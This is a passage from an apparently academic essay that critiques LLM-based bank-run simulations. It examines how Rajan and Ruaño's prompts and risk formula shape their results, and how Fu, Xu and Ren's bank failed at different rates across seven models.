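Rajan and Ruaño validated first and simulated afterwards, and nearly everything that the model saw changed in between:

| | Laboratory check | Bank-run simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Two banks, withdraw or wait in each | Withdraw or stay |
| Character | None reported | Tolerance for risk, trust in bank data and in social media, insured or uninsured |
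| Information | Payoffs of the two banks | Bank's finances and default risk, last round's withdrawals, neighbours' posts |
| Advice | None reported | Lists of conditions that make withdrawing or staying more likely |
| Rounds | First round only | 50 in the main run, with the depositor's last decision in the prompt |
| Invalid answers | Treatment not reported | Counted as "stay" |
| Human data | About 190 choices per risk level | None for individual decisions |

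In the laboratory check, gpt-4.1-mini's withdrawals rose with risk, as people's did, so it is a reasonable candidate for the default depositor in simulations. The check provides no evidence about whether the model would react as people do to posts, insurance or other people's withdrawals, because the subjects saw none of these.

In Rajan and Ruaño's simulation, uninsured depositors withdrew at a rate of 81.3% and insured ones at 34.5%, which they consider consistent with coordination theory and with what happened in March 2023. But in the prompt template that they print, they tell uninsured depositors, under the heading "IMPORTANT", that they will probably lose most or all of their money if the bank fails. Real uninsured depositors may well think the same, but the simulation can't be evidence that they do.

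Rajan and Ruaño also ran the simulation with a simple formula in place of the language model. The formula calculates the probability of withdrawing from the bank's condition, the neighbours' posts and recent withdrawals. The three simulated banks, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, failed in the same order as before. First Republic's failures again rose sharply once news from Silicon Valley Bank spread faster than a certain rate. Shared depositors and dense social networks still reinforced each other, but withdrawal rates were slightly lower.

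Rajan and Ruaño present this as a robustness test, and it does show that the main patterns do not depend on quirks of gpt-4.1-mini. These patterns also appear with simulated depositors whose choices nobody compared with people's, so the laboratory check adds very little support for the patterns.

The agreement between the formula and the language model is not independent evidence about people, because both rules build in the same assumption. The formula makes withdrawal more likely when risk, worried posts and recent withdrawals increase, and the language model's prompt includes the same guidance. After each round, the simulated bank's default risk changes by 0.15w − 0.01(1 − w), where w is the fraction of depositors who withdrew. Apart from random shocks and scripted events, risk therefore rises whenever more than one in sixteen depositors withdraw, and the higher risk makes further withdrawals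 more likely under either rule.

The order of the failures also depends heavily on the inputs. Silicon Valley Bank starts with the highest default risk and follows a script that raises it. It also closes after losing 25% of its deposits, compared with 35% for First Republic and 40% for the regional bank. News from Silicon Valley Bank reaches the regional bank at only a fifth of the strength.

The simulation still fits the exploratory role that Hullman and colleagues describe, because it produces hypotheses that researchers could test with people. They could show volunteers the same bank data with either calm or worried posts and measure how much more often the group that sees worried posts withdraws. A cheaper test, without volunteers, would be to add the simulation's characters and advice to the two-bank prompt one at a time and check whether the model's choices still match the laboratory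 results.

### Bank runs among seven newer models

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a similar bank with seven recent models. In each run, fifteen copies of one model each held a deposit for up to twelve rounds. A depositor who withdrew got back the deposit's face value, while one who stayed to the end received 11.4% more if the bank survived. The bank could pay everyone if everyone stayed, but withdrawals forced it to sell assets at a loss. The prompt explained these rules and contained no characters or social media posts. The only advice in it was that heavy withdrawals in earlier rounds might indicate higher risk.

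The bank failed in 27 of 35 runs, or 77%, but the results varied widely between models. It failed in all five runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash. It survived once with Qwen3.8 Flash, twice with MiniMax-M3 and all five times with DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. Five runs per model are few, and DeepSeek ran with a lower reasoning setting than its default, which may have affected its choices. Still, a researcher who used only one of these models to represent depositors could have concluded that this bank always fails or that it never does, depending on the model.

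Fu and colleagues had no human subjects, and they say that their results are not forecasts of real crises. They did not need people because they were studying what happens when AI agents manage money in the same financial system, so the models were the subjects. Rajan and Ruaño ask about human depositors, so a result that changes with the choice of model is a much bigger problem for them, and their main simulation uses only one model.

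Fu and colleagues' bank also shows what happens to small errors when a decision repeats. If all fifteen deposits are equal, the bank becomes insolvent at the ninth withdrawal. Suppose that each remaining depositor withdraws with a fixed probability of 8% per round, the share of people who withdrew in the first round of the two-bank experiment under low risk. Nobody panics or reacts to anyone else, yet the bank fails in about 70% of runs. (The models did react. In the failing runs withdrawals built up over the rounds, and the average reported probability of withdrawing rose towards 53%.)

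The 8% comes from 189 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 13%. The same bank would fail about 20% of the time at 5% per round and more than 95% of the time at 13%. *AI Behavioral Science* warns that errors in interacting simulations can compound instead of averaging out, and in this example errors compound even without interaction. A model could match the laboratory data as closely as the data allow and still be badly wrong about how often the simulated bank fails.
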